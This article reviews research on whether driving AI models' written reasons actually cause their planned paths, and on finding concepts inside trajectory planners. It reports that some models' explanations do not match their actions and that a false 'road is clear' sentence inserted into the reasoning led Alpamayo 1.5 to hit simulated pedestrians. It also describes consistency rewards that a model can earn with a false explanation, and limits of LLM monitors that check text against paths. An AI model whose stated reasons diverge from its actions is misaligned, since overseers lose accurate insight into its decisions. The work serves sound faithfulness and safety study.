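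NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, write a single sentence that gives a decision and its cause, such as slowing down because the light ahead is red. A separate action head then refines random numbers into a path, and can use the internal states the model computed for the images and the sentence as it does so.

In all four models, the text can affect the path but doesn't have to, because information from the images can also reach the path without passing through the text.

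The developers claim more than this. NVIDIA calls Alpamayo's sentence a "chain of causation" and presents it as a causally linked explanation aligned with the car's actions. NVIDIA reported internal measurements of this alignment but did not publish its method, according to *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Manalu and colleagues report that AutoVLA's developers also present its reasoning as a way to make decisions explainable. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey by NVIDIA researchers, some of whom also worked on Alpamayo-R1, is more cautious. It places ORION among the models that describe a scene before acting and warns that such text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action.

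### ORION's text agrees with its driving

Before replacing any of the text, Nguyen and colleagues at Uber measured how well it agreed with the driving. They ran ORION and both Alpamayo models in the CARLA simulator, in scenes that each contained one thing that mattered, such as a pedestrian, a stopped car or a traffic light.

Their agreement score assigns the text and the plan each a set of possible actions, and counts them as agreeing if the sets overlap. For the plan, it compares the speed *v*′ that the model requests next with the current speed *v*:

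*δ* = (*v*′ − *v*) / *v*

| *δ* | Actions the plan could represent |
|---|---|
| above 0.1 | accelerate |
| 0 to 0.1 | keep speed, accelerate |
| −0.1 to 0 | keep speed, slow down |
| below −0.1 | slow down |

Suppose the car is travelling at 6 metres per second and the written decision is to slow down. If the model's target speed is 5.7 metres per second, *δ* is −0.05 and the speed agrees with the text. If the target is 6.3, *δ* is +0.05 and they disagree. The rules differ slightly below walking pace. The final score weights every metre of road equally, so that a long wait at a red light doesn't dominate it.

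ORION's text agreed with its driving 74–100% of the time, depending on the scene and the distance. The Alpamayo models' text and driving agreed much less often near some obstacles. Close to a crossing pedestrian, agreement fell to 40% for Alpamayo-R1 and 47% for Alpamayo 1.5, partly because the cars braked early and then crept forward while the text still called for slowing down.

On this evidence alone, ORION's text looks the most faithful, but the text and path would also agree if both depended on the images and neither affected the other.

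### Shuffled words slow ORION just as much

Nguyen and colleagues then replaced the text and left everything else unchanged. As a control, they put the text each model had just written back through the same procedure. Alpamayo's path did not change and ORION's moved by less than two millimetres, so the procedure itself had almost no effect on the path.

On an empty road, ORION received texts reporting a pedestrian in the lane, an animal in the lane or a red light, each with a decision to stop. All three texts lengthened ORION's planned path for the next three seconds, by about 0.2 metres on average. When the simulated car followed these paths, it averaged more than 8 metres per second, compared with 6.45 when ORION used its own text.

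They also used a text that ORION had written while braking. The text mentioned a stationary car 30 metres ahead, but the decision it gave was to keep the current speed and follow the lane. Inserting this text at every step of a drive did shorten the path, but so did inserting the same words in random order, and a single repeated word had nearly twice the effect.

| Text given to ORION | Average change in distance planned for the next 3 seconds | Steps with a shorter path |
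|---|---|---|
| Its own text from a moment when it braked | −0.437 m | 81.9% |
| The same words, shuffled | −0.429 m | 81.4% |
| The word "depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.846 m | 90.4% |

ORION used the word "depicts" in every scene description it wrote on this route. The path became 0.23 metres longer with three repetitions of the word in each answer, but 3.7 metres shorter with 150.

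Nguyen and colleagues call ORION's text epiphenomenal, a term normally used for by-products with no effects of their own. That is a little too strong, because the text clearly changes the path, even though its meaning has no consistent effect. If the researchers had only deleted the text, they would have seen the path change and might have concluded that ORION acts on its written reasons.

### Alpamayo 1.5 responds to meaning

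On the same empty road, Alpamayo 1.5 planned to travel 0.39 metres less over the next two seconds when given a sentence about a stopped car in the lane, and 0.35 metres less when given one about a pedestrian. A sentence about accelerating on a clear road increased the planned distance by 0.08 metres. Each change is in the direction that the sentence's meaning suggests.

The effects are small, but they add up when the simulated car follows the plans, because after each slower plan the next one starts from a lower speed. When the sentence about the stopped car was inserted at every step, the car travelled 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it did with the model's own text (95% confidence interval 17.1–23.0). With the sentence about the pedestrian, it travelled 14.9 metres less. The sentence about accelerating made no clear difference over the whole drive.

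Nguyen and colleagues also made the text contradict the images by putting an obstacle in the simulated road and repeatedly inserting a sentence saying the road was clear. With its own text, Alpamayo 1.5 stopped every time. With the false sentence, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in four drives out of four and a pedestrian in the centre in three out of four. The false sentence had no effect when a car blocked the lane. The researchers suggest that text can override what the cameras show when an obstacle is inconspicuous. Three obstacles are too few to tell whether size, position or type made the difference.

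These effects are probably larger than they would be on a real road. NVIDIA trained the Alpamayo models on real recordings, so CARLA's images were unfamiliar to them, and a model that gets less information from its cameras may depend more on its text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the effect sizes as upper bounds, though they expect the effects to have the same direction on real roads. This caveat doesn't apply to ORION, whose training data came from CARLA.

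### Real images and a correction for wording

Manalu and colleagues tested the Alpamayo models and AutoVLA on 349 real driving events in Alpamayo's usual input format. They tested ORION and AutoVLA on 799 scenes based on nuScenes. The models still received their usual information about the car's past motion.

Even a harmless change of wording can move a path slightly. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

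Δ = *D*(path with edited text, original path) − *D*(path with paraphrased text, original path)

Here *D* is the average displacement between two paths from the same model. If an edit moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, then Δ is 0.6 metres. Rewriting Alpamayo 1.5's decision into a different one gave an average Δ of 0.639 metres. For comparison, blanking the model's cameras moved the path by 3.28 metres, so Δ was about 19% of that.

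| Model | Text deleted | Decision swapped with another scene's | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.178 m | 0.022 m | −0.018 m | 0.107 m | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA | 0.667 m | 0.112 m | 0.261 m | 0.037 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 m | 0.070 m | 0.483 m | 0.101 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 m | 0.475 m | 0.639 m | 0.600 m | 3.28 m |

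The AutoVLA row covers the 349 real events, and results on the nuScenes scenes were similar. For ORION and AutoVLA, the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. Rewriting ORION's decision moved its path no further than a paraphrase did, which supports the Uber result with real images instead of simulated ones.

Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Changing the meaning of the text had 14–19% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while deleting the text had almost no effect. A plausible explanation is that the model's own sentence usually repeats what the action head can already get from the images, so deleting it removes little information, while a contradictory sentence adds new information. A deletion test alone would have been misleading for both models, because it would have suggested that ORION acts on its reasons and that Alpamayo 1.5 doesn't.

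Manalu and colleagues conclude that the text is only weakly connected to the driving, but that conclusion depends on their choice to compare changing the text with blanking the cameras. Blanking the cameras removes nearly all the model's information about the road, so even an important sentence would seem to have little effect by comparison. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's planned path by about 2 metres more than a paraphrase did, which could matter a great deal at a crossing.

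Their formula measures only how far a path moves, not whether it moves as the text suggests. The Uber experiments do show this for speed, since "stop" shortened the path and "accelerate" lengthened it.

### Stated direction and removed objects

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' unedited text matched their paths. When AutoVLA's text described a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's path matched its text in 71 of 155 scenes (46%), which is close to chance, and Alpamayo-R1's did in 59 of 121.

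AutoVLA's high rate is another case where the text agrees with the path but has little influence on it, since changing the text's meaning moved the path only a little. The agreement could come from the driving instruction that AutoVLA also receives, because an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a path to the left.

Alpamayo's match rate may be low partly because of how the researchers measured direction. They checked whether the path ended to the left or right of the direction the car had been facing, but a car can move left within its lane and still end up to the right if the road bends that way. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes such a case. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a trash bin, and its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of its initial heading. Measured against the lane, the path went from 0.96 metres right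 of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it, which matches the text. Bends like this would push the match rate towards 50% for any model that often describes small movements within a lane.

In a further test, Manalu and colleagues changed the images and let the models write new text. They erased the object that a model had named as its reason, along with its shadow and reflections, from every camera view and ran the model again. They edited the images for 157 such objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

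In the evaluated examples, the new text no longer described the erased object as present, which is good evidence that the text depends on the images. But the path did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed nearly the same. The motion history may have contributed, because it still came from the drive with the truck. If the car had already begun to move around the truck, a planner that continues its past motion would keep going the same way.

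### One scene where the text had no effect

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, reached a different conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5. Their work is mainly a set of 7,285 questions about causes in driving scenes, but it includes a small replacement experiment. They took one real scene from nuScenes, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light, and gave the model five different texts:

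- a pedestrian is approaching, so be careful
- the light has turned red, so brake immediately
- accelerate through the junction
- turn left
- turn right

If the text affects the path, these should produce five clearly different paths. The researchers repeated the test with the camera images masked, with the motion history masked, and with both masked. They plotted the resulting paths and judged their spread by eye.

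Alpamayo 1.5's five paths stayed together in every condition. The paths of OpenREAD, another driving VLA, also stayed together while it had camera input. They began to separate when the researchers masked the cameras, and separated further when they masked the motion history too. Chembu and colleagues conclude that Alpamayo's action head uses the images and the motion history but not the text.

| | Nguyen and colleagues | Manalu and colleagues | Chembu and colleagues |
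|---|---|---|---|
| Images | simulated, empty roads | 349 real events | one real scene |
| Decisions in the new text | speed | speed, direction or both | speed and direction |
| Motion history | kept | kept | kept, then masked |
| Measure | metres of forward travel | average shift in metres, compared with a paraphrase and with blank cameras | spread of the paths, judged by eye |
| Result for Alpamayo 1.5 | plans 0.35–0.39 m shorter, up to 20.1 m over a drive | 14–19% of the effect of blanking the cameras | no effect |

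Manalu and colleagues also used real images and found an effect, so the kind of image doesn't explain the disagreement. Access to its past motion might make a model rely less on the text, but Chembu and colleagues saw no effect even after masking the motion history, so that doesn't explain the disagreement either.

The measure could explain much of it. At 8 metres per second, a plan of 6.4 seconds covers about 51 metres. On a plot 10 centimetres long, the average shift of 0.64 metres found by Manalu and colleagues would be little more than a millimetre. A change of speed on a straight road is especially easy to miss, because it only makes the line shorter or longer. The 20.1 metres in the Uber study built up over many plans, so a single plan could not have shown it.

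The texts about turning left and right are better evidence because a turn would be easy to see. They fit the finding that we can learn little about Alpamayo's path from its stated direction. The text may affect the model's speed but hardly affect its steering. None of the three studies tested speed and steering separately.

The result with both cameras and motion history masked is harder to explain, because the text was then the main remaining source of information about the scene, yet replacing it still made no visible difference. Either the action head makes no use of the text, which the other two studies contradict, or the new text did not reach it in this experiment. Chembu and colleagues describe no check that it did. Putting the model's own text back would not be a sufficient check, since the path should stay the same whether or not the text arrives. Nguyen and colleagues also compared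 the internal states that the action head receives and found them identical to the normal ones.

Two studies that measured movement in metres over many runs are stronger evidence than one scene judged by eye, and Chembu and colleagues limit their claim to that scene. On balance, Alpamayo 1.5's text probably has a moderate effect on its speed. NVIDIA has since replaced the model with Alpamayo 2 Super, released in August 2026, which none of these studies tested.

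### Text that steers the car passes on its errors

A strong link between text and path makes the text more useful as an explanation, but it also lets mistakes in the text affect the driving. Nguyen and colleagues saw this happen without deliberate deception. On an empty suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that were not there, and it got stuck in all four drives. When the researchers replaced its text with the sentence about a clear road, which had made it hit pedestrians elsewhere, it completed the route every time.

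A simulated robot arm that writes its reasoning before it moves shows the same trade-off (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026, *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*). Its success rate rose by 47.8 percentage points when the researchers gave it a wrong instruction but inserted the correct reasoning, and fell by 20.8 points when they gave it the right instruction but inserted wrong reasoning.

Driving models make enough errors in their written reasons that it matters whether those reasons affect the driving. Yu and colleagues examined 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's texts and judged 50 of them unreliable, mostly because the text relied on something the images did not support. They had chosen the scenes for variety, so the rate in ordinary driving may differ. ORION invented objects in about 60–72% of its texts as it approached a pedestrian standing or walking in its lane. If the text has little effect on the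 driving, such inventions are fairly harmless, but then the text also can't explain what the car does.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest catching invented objects in the text before it reaches the planner, or limiting how much the text can affect decisions that matter for safety. A rule that let the text add braking but never cancel it would have prevented the collisions with pedestrians, though the car would still have stopped for imaginary animals. The rule would also make the text a less faithful explanation, because text describing a clear road could no longer be the reason the car kept going.

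### Training for consistency

During training, developers can also reward a model when its text matches its path. According to Chembu and colleagues, Alpamayo's developers found that rewarding good reasoning alone made the paths less accurate, so they added a reward for consistency. Yu and colleagues list other driving systems with similar rewards.

Such a reward depends on the manoeuvre, not the reason for it. Suppose a car slows down because the brake lights ahead come on, but its text gives a pedestrian as the reason. The text and the path both describe slowing down, so the model gets the full reward despite the false explanation. A model could also earn the reward by deriving matching text and paths from the same images, as ORION might.

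Still, reward-based training may have strengthened the link between Alpamayo's written reasons and its plans. In the Uber study, the sentence about a stopped car shortened Alpamayo-R1's plans by 0.07 metres and Alpamayo 1.5's by 0.39 metres. Nguyen and colleagues credit the newer model's reward-based training, but they also report that Alpamayo 1.5 has a stronger underlying language model and more training data. Manalu and colleagues state that the two models differ only in the later stage of training. If that is wrong, the comparison can't show which change made the difference.

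The reward may also have drawbacks. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% of the questions in *CausalDriveBench* correctly, compared with 70.6% for a general-purpose model from the family it was built on. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the consistency reward trained the model to give only explanations that fit typical driving. They base this on a comparison of three models with different rewards, none of which they retrained. Yu and colleagues also cite a human evaluation of Alpamayo models by Foutter and colleagues, in which reward-based training often improved the paths while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

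*XCoT-VLA* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, describes a model designed to link its stated reasons to its driving. The model chooses two to six items from a fixed list instead of writing free text. The items include "decelerate", "hold for a red light" and "yield to a hazard", and they form part of the input from which the model generates the path. XPeng reports that this reduced the average error along the direction of travel by about 20%. A more accurate path doesn't show that the listed items caused it, however, because the planner also has access to the images and the car's past motion. Swapping one item for another would test this. The items that state a reason also come from after-the-fact labelling, in which several vision-language models proposed causes based on the scene and the recorded action.

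### Using a mismatch as a warning

The text a driving model writes can be useful even if it doesn't cause the path the model plans. If the model writes that it will stay in its lane and then plans to leave it, either the text or the plan is wrong. Yu and colleagues built a monitor that compares the two outputs while the car is driving.

The monitor gives another language model the text and the path, and asks whether they match. The researchers tested it on the 100 reliable texts from their set of 150. They judged that the path failed to carry out the stated manoeuvre in 26 of these cases. Claude Opus 5.5, the best-known of the judges they tried, found 18 of the 26 mismatches when given only the path's coordinates, and wrongly flagged 15 of the 74 matching pairs. When they added the path's position relative to the lane, it found 21 and wrongly flagged 4. Much of the improvement came from no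 longer mistaking bends in the road for sideways manoeuvres.

Mismatched paths were unsafe more often (7 of 26) than the others (2 of 74). The monitor flagged all 7 unsafe mismatched paths, but it also flagged 18 safe paths, so about seven in ten of its warnings were for safe paths.

Speed is also a problem. Alpamayo 1.5 makes a new plan every tenth of a second, but one of the language models used as a judge took 3.75 seconds per plan. A faster model that returns only probabilities needed about a tenth of a second, but it wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 matching pairs. The researchers had also removed the unreliable texts by hand, which a car would have to do by itself.

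Monitors of this kind cannot detect a dangerous plan that matches the model's text. In a separate set of 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, 5 matched the text exactly.

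## Concepts found inside planners that output only a trajectory

Many planners output only a path, so researchers can't test them by replacing a written reason. In 2026, two groups searched for concepts in the internal activity of such planners. Some engineers build named concepts into a planner from the start, but these groups had to find the concepts and then name them.

### Rewriting activity as a few features

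Individual units in a network are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely reason is superposition, in which each unit helps to represent several things.

A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo this mixing. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite the activity *x* of one layer as a sum of a few directions:

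*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *zₘdₘ*

Each direction *dᵢ* belongs to one feature, and *zᵢ* is how active that feature is. The autoencoder computes every *zᵢ* from *x*, keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between the two sides, using no labels and no information about what the original network later does with *x*.

As a toy example, take a layer with two units and an autoencoder with three features:

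- *d*₁ = (1, 0), active when there is a car ahead
- *d*₂ = (0, 1), active when there is a red light
- *d*₃ = (0.6, 0.8), active when cars are queuing at a red light

In one scene the layer's activity is (3, 4). The autoencoder can reconstruct this exactly as 5 × *d*₃ if only one feature may be active, or as 3 × *d*₁ + 4 × *d*₂ if two may be. A perfect reconstruction therefore doesn't show which description fits the planner's computation. If the next layer uses only the first unit, the car affects the plan and the light doesn't, even if the autoencoder activates its queue feature.

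Researchers name a feature by looking for what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common, as with the features in Claude. The name is only a hypothesis, since a feature active in exactly the 40 braking scenes of the 100-scene log could be called "pedestrian", "brake lights" or "slowing down".

### An autoencoder in front of the scores

*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) studies two planners, GTRS and iPAD. Both predict scores for many candidate paths and choose the best path. GTRS predicts separate scores for criteria such as avoiding collisions, making progress and obeying traffic lights, while iPAD predicts mainly one overall score.

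The researchers placed the autoencoder directly before the scoring stage, where the planner has one list of numbers for each candidate path. They chose this point because the list summarises the scene and the planner calculates the scores from it. They left the planner unchanged and trained twelve versions of the autoencoder on GTRS. The version they chose has 256 features, of which 64 are active for any path, and accounted for 99.5% of the variation in these numbers. Versions with more features tended to spread information such as the car's speed over many of them. They were also more likely to memorise particular scenes, because the benchmark, NAVSIM, contains many moments from the same drives.

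Motzkus and Bernhard named the features by looking at the scenes that activated each one most and by grouping features that tended to be active together. One group was active at junctions and lane markings, another when the car followed other road users, and another on straight roads. Several features were active when there was a car ahead, but responded differently to its distance, type and colour. The researchers don't expect every feature to have a clear meaning.

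They also made saliency maps for single features, using a variant of the method that had exposed the copyright tag on the horse pictures. They warn that these maps can mislead. A feature for weather or lighting has no specific location in the image, and in GTRS the maps often marked the centre because of how the network processes images.

Removing whole inputs gave a clearer result. When Motzkus and Bernhard removed iPAD's rear camera, the activity of the features did not change. They also found no measurable gradient from the planner's output back to that camera. The planner apparently didn't use the rear camera at all, though an engineer might have assumed it did so to check for traffic behind.

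### Active features and used features

A feature can be active in a scene without affecting the path. For example, a planner might score the path straight ahead as 10 − 2 × (activity of "car ahead"). On a street lined with parked cars, a "parked cars" feature may be the most active, but it doesn't affect this score. Someone who listed the most active features as the reasons for the plan would wrongly put parked cars first.

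Motzkus and Bernhard therefore report two numbers for each feature. Its activation shows whether the planner has detected something in the scene, and its attribution estimates how much that contributed to the score of a particular path. In their main example, ranking the features by activation gave a considerably different order from ranking them by attribution. The car was behind another vehicle and could have gone straight or turned left. A feature associated with yellow road markings at left turns was highly active, but its attribution was negative for the chosen path, which went straight. Attribution can differ between paths in the same scene, so the same feature might well have had a positive attribution for a left turn.

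### The car ahead and the traffic-light score

The separate scores in GTRS made it possible to ask what each feature was used for. Testing every feature by removal would have taken too long, so Motzkus and Bernhard first estimated each feature's effect from the gradient:

estimated effect = (∂*f* / ∂*zᵢ*) × (*zᵢ* − average *zᵢ*)

Here *f* is one of the predicted scores. They then took the features with the largest estimates and measured their effects directly, by replacing each feature's activity with its average over the dataset and recording how far each score moved. The estimates could have missed some important features, because a gradient can be zero even where a large change would matter, as in the two-pixel picture.

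The "car ahead" features influenced every score, not only those for collisions. Some of this makes sense, since the car in front limits how far the planner's own car can go. The influence on the traffic-light score is more troubling. Motzkus and Bernhard explain it as a correlation learned from the recordings, where a car close in front often coincides with a junction or a traffic light. A planner that relied on this correlation could respond wrongly to a red light on an empty road.

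The replacement shows that feature 58 affects the traffic-light score, but the rest of the explanation depends on the feature's name. In the toy example, most scenes that activate the queue feature also contain a car ahead, so a researcher might name it after the car. But its direction, (0.6, 0.8), has a larger component for the red light than for the car, so it would be appropriate for the feature to affect a traffic-light score.

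Another result does support the name "car ahead". When the researchers repeated the analysis for paths that would probably hit the car in front, these features influenced the collision scores much more strongly, as we would expect if they represent a car ahead and the planner uses them to avoid it.

### Suppressing three features

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS by setting features to zero. They chose feature 177, which had a negative influence on several scores, and two features closely correlated with it. They evaluated the new paths with the benchmark's scoring, not the planner's predicted scores.

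Inserting the autoencoder had already lowered the overall driving score, which runs from 0 to 1, from 0.524 to 0.496, because its reconstruction is not exact. Suppressing the three features raised the score to 0.593, a gain of 0.096 over the planner with the autoencoder and 0.069 over the original planner.

| Score | With autoencoder | Three features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
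| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

Progress fell because the planner now preferred more cautious paths. The drop in progress could explain much of the gain, since a car that travels less far has fewer chances to leave the road or hit something. A comparison with a planner that simply favours shorter paths would show how much the choice of features contributed.

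The driving score also changes with disturbances that don't target particular features. With five autoencoders of the kind the researchers chose, and no features suppressed, the score ranged from 0.418 to 0.552, although all five reproduced at least 96.5% of the variation in the activity. The best one beat the original planner. The range of scores is wider than the gain from suppressing the three features, so the experiment needs a comparison in which researchers repeatedly suppress three features chosen at random. Motzkus and Bernhard don't report one.

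They also don't say what the three features represent. They selected the features for their effects rather than their names, so they improved the score by removing features that nobody had described.

### A route command decoded from the planner that received it

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) used their own, smaller planner in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. It has one front camera and proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds, then chooses the one with the lowest predicted error. They trained an autoencoder with 384 features, 24 of them active at a time, on the planner's activity just before it proposes the paths.

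Grouping the features by which ones were active in the same scenes produced four groups. The first was most active when the car was slow or stopped on a straight route, the second on fast straight roads, the third in left turns and the fourth in right turns. Assigning each scene to its most active group recovered the route intent (left, right or straight) with 98.3% accuracy, although the grouping used no labels.

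The overall accuracy of 98.3% is less impressive given that most of the routes were straight. Accuracy was 99.8% for straight routes, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns, which average to 98.3% only if between 78% and 89% of the scenes were straight. Always answering "straight" would therefore have been right at least 78% of the time. More importantly, the planner receives the route intent as an input, so the result shows that this information was still present in the last layers, not that the planner had worked it out from the road.

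Decoding a concept from a planner doesn't show that the planner uses it. Suppose one layer's activity consists of two numbers, speed and route intent (coded as −1, 0 or 1), and the next layer multiplies speed by 1 and intent by 0. A probe can decode the intent from the first of these layers with 100% accuracy, but changing its value there has no effect on the path.

Gagvani and colleagues also ran interventions, first testing how much the features depended on the camera image. They ran 9,000 images through the planner, each with three route intents and two motion histories, one for a stopped car and one for a car moving at about 6 metres per second. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs for another 18.5%. The remaining two-thirds came from intent and motion alone. These shares depend on the motion histories chosen,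 since histories closer to each other would have produced less variation, but the image clearly had some influence.

Next they edited the images while keeping the intent and motion history fixed. In one example, changing a green light to red changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the path. Some edits also distorted the scene or removed parked cars, and one clearly visible stop sign barely changed the plan.

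They also increased the activity of one feature at a time and ran the rest of the planner again. If the features reliably caused the behavior they were associated with, those that became more active when a light turned red should have increased braking. The direction matched in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance, and the correlation between a feature's response to the light change and its effect on braking was only 0.172. Some individual features had reliable effects. Increasing the activity of feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes they tried. Yet this feature belonged to the group for fast straight driving, so someone who named it after that group would probably not have predicted that it makes the car brake.

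The last experiment used the features to correct the planner's choice among its 50 paths. A small added network, which received the features, reduced the average displacement error of the chosen path by 3.44%, or about 5 centimetres from an original error of 1.40 metres. The same network reduced the error by 2.74% when it received the layer's ordinary activity instead, and by 2.86% with an encoder that started from random weights and learned only this task. So most of the gain came from adding a correction, and the sparse autoencoder contributed roughly one centimetre.

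### Nameable features in random networks

The main doubt about sparse autoencoders comes from applying the randomisation test for saliency maps to them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models and on copies with randomised weights. Another language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, based on the text that activated them, and then used each description to predict which words in other examples would activate the feature. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the descriptions predicted activations about as well in the random copies as in the trained network.

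A random network can have nameable features because its input already has structure. Suppose the input is a sum of a few features, *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the directions. Multiplying it by any random matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The directions have changed, but the same features are active by the same amounts. A real network also contains nonlinear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random layers with such steps seem to preserve this structure or even strengthen it. A planner with random weights would also produce different activity for a road with a car ahead than for an empty one, so an autoencoder might well find a feature there that people would name "car ahead".

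In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the result, one commenter attributes it to the scoring. The commenter argues that random networks mostly produce features that respond to a single word or word fragment, which earn high scores because they are the easiest to describe. Heap and colleagues' measurements fit this argument. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in the trained models, but still to only one or a few in the random ones. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score for nameability doesn't show that autoencoders have learned anything from training, not that they have learned nothing.

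Bricken and colleagues had already run a similar comparison on a small model with shuffled weights. They found many single-word features there too, but could make little sense of the other features. Heap and colleagues also cite an experiment on chess games, in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. So the result for language may not carry over to driving.

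In a planner, the closest equivalent of a single-word feature is one that copies an input such as speed. Motzkus and Bernhard chose their autoencoder partly because single features closely tracked the car's speed, acceleration and route command. GTRS receives all three directly, so a planner with random weights might also do well on this measure and on recovering route intent. Neither driving study reports training an autoencoder on such a planner.

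Bricken and colleagues offer a stronger defence, based on how features affect the model's output. An autoencoder learns only from a layer's activity, without information about the later layers. If changing a feature changes the output in the way its name suggests, the match must come partly from how the model uses that activity, not only from patterns in the data.

This defence also has limits. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to random starting points. They tested both these and normal autoencoders by copying feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" inside a language model. An edit succeeded if the model then placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as its language. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72.

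The restriction was fairly loose, though, because each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. That leaves room for a learned part up to 0.6 times as long as the direction. With fixed random directions, the score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The researchers had also trained a filter to choose which features to copy, so even poor features could be combined into a good edit. A successful edit therefore shows that the model uses the information in the edited activity, but not that the autoencoder divides up this information the way the model does.

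Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features active, as the autoencoders in both driving studies do, recovered 43%. Some of the usual quality scores are also unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin advises against using two of the scores in the standard test suite.

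### Driving results that do not rest on a name

These doubts do not affect the finding about iPAD's rear camera, because the researchers removed an input and the measured activity did not change, whatever the features represent. The result with the edited traffic light is similar. Only the image was edited, and the plan changed to a stop, so the planner was using something in the image. That was most likely the light, provided the editing program altered little else.

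The results of the experiments that changed features directly also hold, but as findings about directions in the planner's activity. Replacing feature 58 changes the traffic-light score, and suppressing three features makes GTRS drive more cautiously, whether or not the features are named correctly. Many other sets of directions might have similar effects. The names of the groups and the 98.3% accuracy have less support, since both come from observing which features are active in which scenes.

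Editing the image could test whether feature 58 is named correctly. Researchers could take scenes with a car waiting at a red light and erase the car, leaving the light, the junction and the planner's other inputs unchanged. If the feature's activity drops and the predicted traffic-light score changes with it, the planner judges traffic lights partly by the car ahead. If the feature stays active, it probably represents the junction or the light, and its influence on the score would not be a fault.

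## A robotaxi planner made to decide through named concepts

The features researchers found in GTRS had no names until someone looked at the scenes that activated them. Engineers can instead choose the names first, train a layer to output one value for each, and let the rest of the network use only those values. Such a layer is called a concept bottleneck. A bird classifier with a bottleneck first outputs values for concepts such as "red wing" and "curved beak", then predicts the species from those values alone. A user can read the values and correct a wrong one, which may change the prediction.

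Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional built a layer like this into a planner and drove a real car with it. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) call the system CW-Net, for concept-wrapper network. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in *Nature* in September 2026.

### Scoring paths from concept values

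The original planner doesn't use camera images directly. Its input is a description of the road users, the map and the route, which a separate perception system supplies. The planner then chooses a path in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the description into a list of numbers, *h*.
2. A generator proposes candidate paths, *τ₁* to *τₖ*. In the preprint there are 146.
3. A second encoder, *E*, combines *h* with each candidate.
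4. A final layer, *R*, scores each candidate for how closely it resembles human driving, and the car follows the candidate with the highest score.

The score of candidate *i* is therefore

*rᵢ* = *R*(*E*(*h*, *τᵢ*))

CW-Net replaces the final layer with two new ones:

*r′ᵢ* = *R′*(*C*(*E*(*h*, *τᵢ*)))

Here the concept classifier *C* outputs a value for each named concept, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle". The new final layer, *R′*, receives only these values. Kenny and colleagues trained the two new layers together and left the rest of the planner unchanged. The classifier learned from scenes labeled by type, and the final layer learned to prefer the same paths as the original planner.

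Under the second formula, two candidates with the same concept values must get the same score, and the scene can affect the choice only by changing those values. Kenny and colleagues therefore conclude that the values are a causally faithful explanation. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026), Tomov, a co-author of the study, contrasts this with explanations in ordinary language, which may be easy to understand but inaccurate. In the driving VLAs that write their reasons, nothing guarantees that those reasons determine the choice.

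In the preprint's simulated drives, CW-Net's results were within 1% of the original planner's on every measure. On average, the concept classifier detected 77% of the scenes in which a concept was present, but only 23% of its detections were right. Its mean F1 score, which combines these two rates and would be 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.31. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled scenes.

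### Parked cars, a cone and a cyclist

For the preprint, Kenny and colleagues tested the car on a closed course and a private lot, with a safety driver at the wheel and the concept values on a screen. They describe three situations in which the values contradicted what the driver believed.

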